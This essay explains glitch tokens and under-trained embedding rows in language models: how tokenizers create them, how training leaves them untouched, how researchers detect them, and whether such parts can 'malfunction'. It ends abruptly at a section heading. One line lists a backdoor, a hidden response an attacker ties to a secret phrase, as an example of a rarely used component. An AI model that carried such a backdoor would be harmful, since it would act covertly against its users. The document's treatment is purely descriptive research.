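# Glitch tokens, dead units and other network components without a training history of use: can they malfunction?

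## What it means for a component to have no history of use

A training program feeds a neural network examples, measures its errors and adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, to reduce those errors. This process shapes most parts of the finished network, but it hardly affects some of them. A language model's vocabulary can include entries that never appeared in its training text. Other parts output zero on every input anyone has tried, or would be used only for a very unusual input. These parts rarely cause trouble because they are rarely used. When an input does reach one of them, the result can be erratic. Whether to call this a malfunction depends on what gives a part its function, which philosophers of biology have debated for decades.

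Lennart Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to repeat the glitch token "ауааԥсыра", the word for "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. GPT-5 returned "ആളുകൾ", a word in Malayalam, a language of southern India. A glitch token is a vocabulary entry on which a model fails simple tasks such as repeating a string. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, report that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They cite only one forum post for each model, and the GPT-6 post is a bug report about an endless repetition loop, which could have other causes.

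Something certainly went wrong for the user. But a malfunction is the failure of a particular part to do its job, and we can't say which part of GPT-5 failed without knowing what its parts are.

### The parts, and how training changes them

A language model takes in text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and can be words, fragments of words or sometimes single bytes. The vocabulary of OpenAI's openly released model gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens, according to the model's documentation. For each token, the model stores a list of numbers called the embedding row, which it looks up whenever the token occurs in the input. Nobody writes the token's spelling into this row, so the model has to learn anything it can do with the spelling during training.

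The numbers then pass through layers of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and, in one common design, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. After the last layer, the model compares its final internal vector, h, with a second row for each token, called the output row. This comparison gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The weights are all the adjustable numbers in the model, including those in the embedding rows. In this report, a component is any separable part of the model: a row, a unit, an attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text), an expert (one of several parallel blocks, of which some models run only a few at a time), or a pathway made of these.

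Training text supplies the right answer, namely the token that actually came next. The loss is a measure of how badly the model did, usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. A probability of 0.25 makes a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 brings it down to about 0.69. A gradient step then moves each weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss L:

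w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Training repeats this step a very large number of times. If a weight had no influence on the output for the current text, its derivative is zero and the step leaves it unchanged. A component's history of use is the record of the computations it took part in whose results then changed its weights. A component has no history of use if it never took part in any such computation.

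The failure in GPT-5 may have come from the embedding row for the Abkhaz word, or from later layers that mishandled that row. Tang and colleagues have relevant evidence from other models. They took glitch tokens in ten openly available models and replaced each one with a sequence of other tokens that spell the same bytes, without changing any weights. They searched for the substitute that worked best for each token. After the swap, 85.10% of the glitch tokens passed tests of repeating, spelling and counting characters. In those cases the later layers could do the task once they received familiar rows, so the problem lay in the original row or in the fit between that row and the later layers. GPT-5 was not among the ten models, but the row still seems the more likely source of its failure.

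### Two accounts of function

A part malfunctions when it fails to perform its function, so the row could malfunction only if it had a function. Philosophers have offered many theories of what functions are, and two matter most here.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effect account of function in the 1980s and 1990s. In the philosopher Garson's restatement, a trait's function is whatever natural selection, or some comparable process, recently selected it for. Hearts pump blood and thump, but only pumping helped earlier animals survive and breed, which is part of the reason hearts exist today. Pumping is therefore the function, and thumping is a side effect. Garson distinguishes a heart's function, which depends entirely on its history, from its ability to pump, which depends on its present condition. A heart in cardiac arrest is malfunctioning because it still has its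 function but fails to perform it. By contrast, Garson remarks that a rock without valuable minerals may disappoint a prospector, but nothing has gone wrong with the rock.

The causal-role account comes from Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). Cummins thought that scientists cite functions to explain what a system can do, not why its parts are there. If a good analysis explains one of a system's capacities partly by what a part can do in that system, then doing that is the part's function, relative to that analysis. The circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and wastes around the body, and physiologists explain this partly by the heart's ability to pump, so pumping is the heart's function, whether or not the heart was selected for it.

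Cummins's definition requires that x *can* do φ. A heart with a hole in its septum, the wall between its chambers, may be unable to circulate enough blood to sustain life. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) uses this example and concludes that, on this definition, the heart "simply lacks that function". A part cannot fail at a function it lacks. Many philosophers count this against the account because they want a theory of function to allow for malfunction, but Cummins rejects that demand.

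Now take the embedding row of a token that never occurred in the training text. If training is the process that plays the part of selection in a network, nothing in this row's past gave it a job. If the row's function has to come from what it contributes to the model's ability to repeat text, it contributes nothing useful, and so has no function there either. On a first pass, then, neither account yields a malfunction. The reasons are different, though: the row lacks a history in the one case and a capacity in the other. The two accounts will come apart over a component that has the capacity without the history. (The philosophers' standard example is Swampman, an exact copy of a living man that a lightning strike assembles by chance.)

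### Five histories

It would be a mistake to treat every neglected component as a blank. Training can leave a part alone, or nearly alone, in at least five ways:

1. Data never updated it. Example: the embedding row of a reserved token that no training text contains.
2. Data updated it only as a wrong answer. Example: the output row of that same token.
3. Data updated it a few times. Example: the embedding row of a spam phrase that occurs in a handful of documents.
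4. It was active early in training and then fell silent. Example: a unit whose weighted sum turned negative for every training input after one large step.
5. It is well trained, but ordinary input seldom or never runs it. Example: a backdoor, a response that an attacker trains into a model and ties to a secret phrase.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain the mechanism that lets one token supply the examples for both of the first two histories. Many models keep their embedding rows and output rows in separate tables. When a token is absent from the training text, no gradient reaches its embedding row. Only weight decay can change the row, by shrinking its weights by a tiny fraction at each step regardless of what the row does. The row drifts towards zero if the developers apply weight decay to that table, and otherwise keeps its starting value.

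Finke found what look like such rows in gpt-oss. About 936 rows, just under 0.5% of the vocabulary, had a length of around 2, while the longest exceeded 200. The short rows belonged to reserved tokens, a few rare bytes and one unusual byte sequence. A commenter on the article warned that many factors affect a row's length, and that a short row can be taken as unused only under particular training settings, so the figure is only a good guess.

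The output row has a busier life. The model scores every token at every position, including tokens that are never right. Write p for the probability the model gives to a wrong token and u for that token's output row. With the loss described above, the derivative with respect to u is p·h, so the gradient step is

u ← u − η · p · h

which pushes the row away from the model's current vector h. The correct token's row moves towards h. An absent token only ever gets the push away, at step after step, and Land and Bartolo observe that the output rows of untrained tokens come to point in a similar direction as a result. This lets the model reliably give them very low scores. Such a row has a long record of being changed by data, and the whole record points one way: keep this token out of the output. When a user then asks for the token and the model does not produce it, the output row is behaving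 just as training shaped it to behave. That is an awkward candidate for a malfunction.

Some models use a single embedding table for both input and output. In those models, even if a token never appears in the training data, training still updates its row, because the token counts as a wrong answer at every prediction and its score is pushed down. Whether a row is ever updated can therefore depend on a design choice unrelated to the token.

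The silent unit was used earlier in training and then stopped being used. Its output is now zero on all the training inputs, so the derivatives of its weights are also zero, and gradient steps on those inputs cannot revive it unless changes elsewhere in the network alter what reaches it. Garson's definition refers to *recent* selection, which leaves open whether the unit still has the function it once had or has lost it, as an organ might after ages of disuse. The backdoor has no gap in its training but is not exercised afterward, which on a selected-effect view does not prevent it from having a function. "No history of use" is literally true only of a component that data never updated.

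The row behind GPT-5's odd reply was probably updated during training. Finke's list of very short rows has no Abkhaz words in it, and Abkhaz tokens appear among the longest rows for text outside the basic Latin character set, which is hard to explain if training never updated them. The Malayalam word that GPT-5 returned means "people", according to Finke's dictionary. That is close in meaning to "population", though the two words have nothing in common as strings. A single reply could be a coincidence, and the row lengths come from gpt-oss, which is relevant to GPT-5 only because, as Finke says, the two share a token list. But the evidence leans towards a row that was updated a few times, enough to place it close to the right meaning but not enough for GPT-5 to reproduce the word.

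This is why it helps to distinguish a token's behaviour from its history. Land and Bartolo call a token untrained only when evidence clearly indicates that the training data never contained it, and under-trained otherwise. Their checks typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary as under-trained. Tang and colleagues use behaviour alone, and count a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Between 11.86% and 19.50% of the vocabulary fails this test, depending on the model. The two teams tested mostly different models and set different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. But missing training data is unlikely to explain all of the failures Tang and colleagues found, especially as 15% to 29% of the failing tokens fail only at counting characters.

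### What the word "malfunction" commits one to

Calling something a malfunction implies that a part fell short of a standard. The standard is easy to name for a heart in arrest, but it isn't clear that one exists for an embedding row that no training example ever reached, and an engineer who assumes it does will look for the wrong thing. A broken part has an earlier working state, or at least working siblings with the same job, and a repair brings it back into line with them. The untouched row never had a working state. It holds its random starting values, perhaps shrunk by weight decay, and whatever the later layers compute from them is closer to the weathering of Garson's rock than to the failure of a heart.

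OpenAI presumably wants its models to repeat text on request, and GPT-5 as a whole still fell short of that standard, whether or not the row malfunctioned. A system can fail to do what people want even if none of its components fails at a function of its own. Whether that is true of these components is harder to settle, because it depends on what training did to them and on whether a standard can come from something other than their past.

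## How a token can be in the vocabulary and stay untrained

Developers set a language model's vocabulary before training it. An algorithm builds the vocabulary from a sample of text, which is usually smaller than the training text and sometimes quite different from it. The algorithm only counts how often pieces of text appear next to each other in that sample, so it doesn't account for how often each entry will appear in training.

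### Byte-pair encoding

The most common algorithm for building a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes as its tokens. At each step it finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces the pair with that token throughout the sample. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose.

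Suppose the whole sample is "pep pepper pepper", and no merge may cross a space:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | p·e·p, p·e·p·p·e·r, p·e·p·p·e·r |
| 1 | p + e | 5 | pe·p, pe·p·pe·r, pe·p·pe·r |
| 2 | pe + p | 3 | pep, pep·pe·r, pep·pe·r |
| 3 | pep + pe | 2 | pep, peppe·r, peppe·r |
| 4 | peppe + r | 2 | pep, pepper, pepper |

(At the third merge, pe + r also occurs twice. The example takes the pair further to the left.)

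To encode new text, the tokenizer repeats these merges in the same order. When it encodes "pepper", it always forms "peppe" first and then merges it with the final "r". "Peppe" stays in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer can only output it for text that has those five letters without an "r" after them, which hardly ever happens in English. The fragment "pe" is more useful, since "pen" is encoded as "pe" and "n".

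The same thing happens in real vocabularies. Land and Bartolo found the token " TheNitrome" in the vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, left over from the longer token " TheNitromeFan". (The leading space is part of each token.) Many of GPT-2's under-trained tokens are usernames or pieces of usernames like this one.

A username can get into the vocabulary because the algorithm counts occurrences regardless of where they occur. A string repeated a thousand times in one document counts as much as a string used once in each of a thousand documents. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, an open model for code, to a single document that repeats placeholder Latin to show how long a Java variable name can get. Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) found in *From Where Words Come* that one of these tokens misspells "ipsum" as "ipum", so another project could use the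 same placeholder text and still never produce the token. Many of the intermediate pieces that the algorithm built to form the token are under-trained too.

Chizhov and colleagues then changed the merge rule. Ordinary byte-pair encoding merges the pair with the highest frequency F. Their best variant merges the pair with the highest value of

F · log R · L

where R is the number of code repositories that contain the pair and L is the number of programming languages that do. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a pair from a single repository scores nothing. They trained small models of 100 million parameters with each rule and tested the 646 most suspicious tokens in each. The number that the model could not repeat fell from 640 to 44. The survivors are mostly fragments such as "OOLEAN" and "trieve", which the algorithm needs on the way to "BOOLEAN" and "retrieve". A better merge rule can therefore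 remove most of the junk, but a few leftovers come with the method.

### Other ways in

Developers often reuse a tokenizer that someone else built from different text. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, uses GPT-2's tokenizer, including its username tokens, although GPT-J's training text was less similar than GPT-2's to the text used to build that tokenizer.

Bytes are another source of untrained tokens. A vocabulary that starts from bytes normally has an entry for each of the 256 byte values. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, uses one to four bytes per character, and 13 of the values can never appear in valid text. In hexadecimal they are C0, C1 and F5 to FF. C0 and C1 would begin a two-byte encoding of a character that needs only one byte, and the other eleven would begin characters beyond the end of the Unicode range.

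Developers also add entries by hand, for example to reserve tokens for later use or to pad the table to a convenient size. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, has 248,077 real entries and 243 padding rows that its tokenizer can never select. Sometimes a manual addition goes wrong. Land and Bartolo found over 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models that the tokenizer never produces, and the weights suggest that they were never trained.

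A reserved token isn't always untrained, though. Land and Bartolo often found signs of training in control tokens that should never occur in ordinary text. They suspect that code repositories and guides about language models contain these tokens written out as plain text, and that some tokenizers encode that text as the actual control tokens.

### What training does to the output row

The previous section gave the gradient step for a wrong answer. The derivation is short, and it explains why untrained output rows end up looking alike. Write u_i for the output row of token i, h for the model's final vector, and t for the correct next token. The model computes

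s_i = u_i · h  and  p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

and the loss is L = −ln p_t. The derivative of L with respect to the score s_i is p_i for a wrong token and p_t − 1 for the correct one. Since s_i changes with u_i at the rate h, it follows that

∂L/∂u_i = p_i · h for a wrong token, and (p_t − 1) · h for the correct one.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive the same result. A token that never occurs in the training text is never the correct one. After T steps of plain gradient descent its output row is therefore

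u_i(T) = u_i(0) − η · Σ p_i(τ) · h(τ)

with the sum running over all steps τ. Now take two absent tokens. At every step they meet the same h, and only their probabilities can differ. If one of them has the higher score, it also gets the harder push, which narrows the gap. The two sums come out as nearly the same vector, and weight decay, where the developers use it, wears away whatever difference the rows started with. Two rows that start out equal stay equal.

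Zhang and colleagues report, for example, that all 478 reserved tokens in MiniCPM5-2B, a small open model from 2026, have the same output row. Equal starting values would produce this result, but so would copying one row over the others after training.

In plain gradient descent the push fades as p_i falls. But most developers train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. For a token that never occurs, this roughly means dividing a small number by itself. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, works out the extreme case, sign descent, in a stripped-down model that has one adjustable score per token and no context. Sign descent keeps only the direction of each gradient, so the score of an absent token falls by η at every step:

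s_i(T) = s_i(0) − η · T

The token's logit does not fall more slowly as the token becomes less probable. Part of the fall is shared by every token in the vocabulary and so does not change the probabilities, but the rest keeps making the token less probable.

Tokens that do occur now and then suffer from a related effect. Kar considers RMSProp, a close relative of Adam without momentum, and a token that turns up at regular intervals. Let κ be the number of steps between two occurrences divided by the number of steps over which the optimizer averages. When the intervals are long, the token's probability settles at a fraction

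κ / (2 · (e^(κ/2) − 1))

of its true frequency in the data. That fraction is 0.77 for κ = 1 and only 0.034 for κ = 10. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, and in Kar's simulations random intervals made the bias worse for very rare tokens. With a common setting of the optimizer and 4,096 tokens per step, κ exceeds 10 for every token rarer than about one in 830,000. Larger batches move that threshold down in proportion, so the effect in a large commercial model could be much smaller, and Kar's own experiments were small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Still, a rare token's poor showing in the output may owe something to the optimizer as well as to the shortage of examples.

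### What training does to the embedding row

A separately stored embedding row e has a much quieter time, since only weight decay can change it if the token never occurs. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies the row by 1 − ηλ, which gives

e(T) = (1 − ηλ)^T · e(0)

With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and T = 100,000, each step multiplies the row by 0.99997, leaving about 5% of its starting length after the last step. The row still points in its original random direction. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. If it falls in a straight line from 0.0003 to zero, its average halves and about 22% of the length remains.

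Whether an unused embedding row shrinks during training depends on how the software applies weight decay. Land and Bartolo compared several open models and found three practices. The first version of OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, applied no weight decay to the embedding rows, so an unused row keeps its starting length. GPT-NeoX and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, decay only the weights that the current text uses, so their unused rows don't shrink either. OLMo v1.7 decays every row, and its untrained rows have shrunk almost to zero. A row's length is therefore informative only when compared with other rows of the same model.

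### When one row does both jobs

In a model with a single, or tied, table, an absent token's row receives the full series of output pushes. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured how strongly each use shapes a tied table. They trained a tied version of OLMo with one billion parameters and recorded the gradients from both sides. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output side supplied about 70% of the total. A finished tied table also resembled the output table of a comparable untied model more than its input table, with average cosine similarities of 0.72 and 0.53 after a linear alignment. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

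Those figures are averages over all tokens. For a token that never occurs in the training data, all of the data gradient comes from the output side. When a user finally types that token into an untied model, the first layers receive random starting values, perhaps much reduced. In a tied model, they receive a vector that training has shaped for a different job, keeping the token out of the output, so the row can't be called blank even if an untied row can.

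Chizhov and colleagues planted three dummy tokens in each of their models. According to their list of settings, the models tie the input and output embedding tables, so every update from the output side must have changed the dummy tokens' embeddings, although they write that these embeddings do not change during training.

GPT-2 and Google's first Gemma models tie their input and output tables. Separate tables are more common in larger and newer models. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and 3, and the Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters have them, while the smaller Qwen3 models use one shared table.

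### Finding untrained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo used these two effects to build a detection method, which later work largely builds on. They first check the tokenizer by decoding each token into text and encoding that text again. If this produces a different token, the original is unreachable. They set aside unreachable tokens and tokens that contain only part of a character, because no simple prompt can test them.

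They then rank the remaining tokens by one of two indicators. For untied models they use the length, or norm, of the embedding row,

‖e_i‖ = √(Σ_k e_ik²)

and treat the shortest rows as the most suspicious. For tied models they rely on the shared direction of untrained output rows. They take a set R of tokens that they know to be unused, such as reserved entries, and average their output rows:

u_ref = (1/|R|) · Σ u_i, for i in R

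The indicator for any token i is then its cosine distance from that average,

C_i = 1 − (u_i · u_ref) / (‖u_i‖ · ‖u_ref‖)

which is 0 for a row that points exactly the same way. Somebody has to supply the reference tokens. *MUTANT* (2025), on tokenizers for several languages, describes the same trick that Chizhov and colleagues used: add a few dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training and make sure that they never occur.

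Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that Adam also pushes all output rows in a common direction, which could make this indicator less reliable because trained rows would resemble untrained ones. Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average row first. The number of tokens they could confirm rose in some models and fell in others, so they kept the simpler formula.

An indicator only ranks tokens, so the researchers finish by testing how the model behaves. They take the 2% of tokens ranked most suspicious and give the model three prompts that make repeating the token almost unavoidable. One prompt describes a device that echoes its input and includes many examples. If the model gives the token a probability below 1% on all three prompts, they count it as confirmed to be undertrained.

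Land and Bartolo could check the indicators on OLMo v1.7 against how often each token occurs in the training data, because the model's developers could supply the counts. Row length and cosine distance both followed these counts closely across ten orders of magnitude. The researchers also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens, about a fiftieth of the total, found 175 of the 191, or 92%.

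The number of confirmed tokens varies widely between models, and the differences show that such tokens can arise when a tokenizer is built from different data than the model is trained on. In GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from the model's training dataset, Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 tokens out of 993 candidates. In GPT-J, which borrowed GPT-2's tokenizer, they confirmed 200 out of 999, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that has become the best-known glitch token. That token did not fail the test in GPT-2.

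GPT-NeoX and GPT-J have different vocabularies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training data. OLMo v1.7 makes a better comparison because it uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer with different training data. It has 175 undertrained tokens, compared with 10 in GPT-NeoX and 14 in Pythia, which shares both the tokenizer and the data with GPT-NeoX. So the mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model accounts for most of the undertrained tokens, and the same token can be well trained in one model and barely trained in another.

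The 1% test confirms tokens that the model can't produce on request, usually but not always because they lack training. Jamba, a model from the company AI21, has a marker for the start of a text that occurs constantly in its training data, but only as input. The model gives it a probability of about one in a hundred million, so it fails the test as badly as an untrained token. Model size also seems to affect the results. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 tokens in Gemma 2B and 800 in Gemma 7B, which share a vocabulary. Perhaps the larger model was trained on more text, or perhaps it learned more from the same few examples.

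### Short rows and long rows in newer models

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a harder case because outsiders have its weights but not its training data. The analysis behind the Abkhaz example attributed gpt-oss's very short rows, about 2 in length, to weight decay on unused rows. The commenter objected that this explanation assumes a particular kind of decay and separate input and output tables.

The objection is fair, but it applies only to the claim that decay shortened the rows, not to the claim that they are unused. Eleven of the short rows belong to the byte values F5 to FF, which valid text can't contain, and this is good evidence that the group consists of unused rows. The weights don't show whether decay was responsible, because a row that began with a length of 40 and lost 95% of it looks just like a row that began with a length of 2 and never changed.

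Zhang and colleagues used the same reasoning on four newer open models. They took padding rows or reserved tokens as a baseline for zero training, and then looked at the rows for single bytes:

| Model | Typical length, unused rows | Typical length, ordinary rows | Token frequency with the longest rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.228 | 0.93 | about 1 in 5,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.199 | 0.89 | about 1 in 180,000 |
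| MiniCPM5-2B | 0 | 0.81 | about 1 in 56,000 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 0.019 | 1.60 | no peak below the most frequent tokens |

In all four models, the 13 impossible byte values were the only ones of the 128 outside the basic Latin range with unusually short rows. The rest had clearly been trained, including three rare bytes, F1 to F3, that never appeared when Zhang and colleagues encoded 540 megabytes of public text. The weights therefore held traces of training text that the sample had missed.

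The last column shows the limits of using row length to judge training. In three of the four models, rows get longer as tokens become more frequent, then get shorter again past a certain frequency. When Zhang and colleagues used the length of a byte's row to estimate how often the byte had occurred, their estimates were within a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B, but too low by a factor of 50 or more for Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B. A very short row is a reliable sign of disuse in these models, but a longer row is a poor measure of how much training it has had.

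The long rows in gpt-oss are stronger evidence for the same point. The row for "The" has a length of 233. The row for "彩娱乐彩票", a phrase from Chinese lottery advertising, has a length of 208, but neither GPT-5 nor any of four related OpenAI models translated the phrase correctly in four attempts. Many other spam phrases have rows of about the same length. If the tables are separate, these rows can't be unused, because unused rows in the same table have a length of around 2. Training changed the spam phrases' rows a lot without teaching the models what the phrases mean.

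Why that happened is uncertain. The spam may have been more common in the training text than anyone intended. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) argues something similar about Qwen2.5-1.5B, where clusters of objectionable vocabulary are so prominent in the output table that they suggest the tokens occurred too often rather than too rarely. The optimizer may also have contributed. Adam scales up the updates for rare tokens, so repeated appearances on near-identical spam pages might push a row far in one direction while teaching the model very little. This is a guess that the released weights alone can't confirm.

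Most tokens that cause trouble probably have some training history. A tokenizer can't select a padding row, and an impossible byte only reaches a model through corrupted or deliberately malformed input. Reserved tokens are easier to reach, but only where the tokenizer accepts them as typed text. The usernames, code fragments and spam phrases that people can type have often been trained a little, however briefly or unevenly.

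## What models do when given such a token

### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins found the best-known glitch token by accident around the start of 2023. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) describes how they were developing a way to search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. The search works only because tokens with related meanings tend to have embedding rows close together. To explore this, they grouped the rows into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. The same few tokens kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and they were unrelated to the clusters' meanings. Many of their rows lay unusually close to the average of all 50,257 rows in the vocabulary.

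Web searches told the two researchers little about the strings, so they asked ChatGPT. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

Rumbelow and Watkins also list the 50 rows closest to the average in GPT-J. The first 28 lie at almost the same distance, between 0.0618 and 0.0642, and are followed by a small gap. Fifteen of the 28 are strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". The other 13 are single bytes, and their positions in the vocabulary show that they are the values valid text can't contain, so ordinary training text could not have updated their rows. The " SolidGoldMagikarp" row lies at nearly the same distance from the average as these, which is good evidence that the string hardly ever appeared in GPT-J's training text.

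Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw web text, including shop software and game logs, and then trained its models on more carefully selected text. Commenters on their post traced several of the usernames to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one comment at a time. Willison (2023) notes that the user davidjl123, the likely source of the token " davidjl", made 163,477 posts there. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it left those comments out of the training text, but counts from a similar dataset fit that explanation. *Glitch Token Catalog* searched OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and found that most documented glitch tokens are rare in it, with some exceptions.

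### Substitutes, evasions and insults

Rumbelow and Watkins went on to test an early GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, with twelve wordings of a request to repeat a string. The replies varied much more than ChatGPT's:

| Kind of reply | Token in the request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" |
| Wrong spelling | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
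| Evasion | various | "I can't hear you." |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Non sequitur | " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." |

Some of these responses changed when the researchers repeated the request, even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable next token. They guessed that several continuations had nearly equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model chose. A commenter replied that OpenAI's models also varied slightly on ordinary prompts, which suggests that glitch tokens made an existing instability easier to see.

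Other replies were very stable. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), an online thread from the same week, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", while text-davinci-002 reliably produced "disperse". Even an untrained row can lead to stable replies, because it gives the later layers the same input every time. If those layers treat it as roughly the row for some ordinary word, they'll do so consistently, and closely related models may produce similar words.

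The substitutes can also reflect training. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and a commenter found other r/counting usernames that it sometimes took for numbers. The commenter suggested that the training data included some counting threads, in which a username would nearly always appear among numbers. If so, ChatGPT had learned a little about these tokens, but it was misleading.

To find more cases, Rumbelow and Watkins ran the whole vocabulary through davinci-instruct-beta and gave the few thousand suspects to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 problem tokens, of which they described about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". A typical "merely confused" token is "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". ChatGPT had clearly learned which word the fragment belongs to and could produce "bsite" when coaxed, but it had difficulty repeating the fragment alone.

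### Sorting the failures

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, made the first large classification. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three. This gave them 7,895 glitch tokens, whose effects they sorted into five kinds:

- spelling mistakes, such as "hierarchy" becoming "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y";
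- statements that the model can't do the task;
- hallucinated completions, such as " davidjl" becoming "justice";
- repetition of the question, or a request for the missing string;
- random characters, in reply to tokens made up only of symbols.

In the repetition task, the most common failure for all seven models was to produce random characters, which accounted for 80.22% of failures for GPT-3.5-turbo and 72.43% for GPT-4. In the spelling task, misspellings were the most common failure for five of the seven. Li and colleagues defined any wrong number as a hallucination, so they classified every failure to count characters as one.

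Li and colleagues also sorted the tokens by appearance into joined words ("ByPrimaryKey"), meaningless letters ("davidjl"), symbols, mixtures of letters and symbols, and strings with characters outside the basic Latin set ("réalis"). The symbol group was the largest in OpenAI's models, and the last group was the largest in the four models with a Llama tokenizer. These categories don't show whether a token appeared in training, and several of the examples almost certainly did. Llama-2-13B repeated "wurden", a common German verb form, as "werden". Vicuna-13B spelled "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n". They also list GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word as a symptom, although their definition excludes cases in which a model objects on safety grounds.

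Their frequency counts support the same conclusion. On average, glitch tokens for the model concerned made up 3.39% of the tokens in Alpaca-52k, a set of instructions and answers, and a little over 2% in two collections of ChatGPT conversations. Tokens that make up one-fiftieth of ordinary chat are very unlikely to be missing from a large training set.

Meta trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on the same data with the same tokenizer, so a token missing from one model's training text is also missing from the other's. Yet the two models had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of 33.56%. Missing data therefore can't fully explain the glitch tokens found in only one of them.

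Testing every token took Li and colleagues over a week per model, so they built a faster search called GlitchHunter, which uses the tendency of glitch tokens to cluster in embedding space. It cut testing time by about 80% but found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens on average. GlitchMiner, a 2026 method, guides its search with gradients instead. According to Tang and colleagues, it also identifies glitch tokens by whether the model can repeat them. Both methods therefore search for failures regardless of their cause.

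### 22,026 tokens or 556

In their GlitchPatch study, Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in ten models on the same three tasks and accepted only exact answers. The failure rate was lowest in Qwen3.8-27B and highest in Mistral-7B, although Mistral-7B has the smallest vocabulary of the ten. They counted 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 17.17% of its vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B.

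The difference looks like a contradiction until one lines up what each team counted:

| Criterion | Tokens tested | Tokens that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to repeat, spell or count characters | all 128,256 | 22,026 |
| Fails to repeat or spell | all 128,256 | 16,579 |
| Fails to repeat | all 128,256 | 11,733 |
| Gets a probability below 1% on three repetition prompts | about 2,500, the most suspicious by their weights | 556 |

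Dropping the spelling and counting tasks removes almost half of the tokens, but those that fail repetition still outnumber Land and Bartolo's total by 21 to 1. Land and Bartolo tested only a shortlist of tokens, but that probably explains little of the gap. If their shortlist included 92% of the under-trained tokens, as it did in OLMo v1.7, a full search of Llama 3 8B would have added only about 50.

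Most of the remaining gap probably comes from one repetition test being stricter than the other. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and a more familiar word 40%. Tang and colleagues always take the most probable token, so the model gets the answer wrong and the token counts as a glitch. The same token would pass Land and Bartolo's test, because 30% is far above their 1% limit, and their prompts also make repetition as easy as possible. A fragment like "bsite" could easily fail the stricter test and show no sign of being under-trained.

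The two checkpoints also differ. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a later version that Meta trained further to follow instructions, which could have raised or lowered the count. Running both tests on one checkpoint would show how much this difference matters. The count also varies with model size. Tang and colleagues found 15,878 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, over 6,000 fewer than in the 8B model with the same vocabulary.

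Failing a task and never having been trained are therefore different properties of a token. Lack of training is one cause of failure, and probably the main one for tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp", but it can't explain why "doesn" fails. *Glitch Token Catalog* also reports that some of the rarest tokens tested didn't misbehave, though most did.

### Sending the same bytes through other tokens

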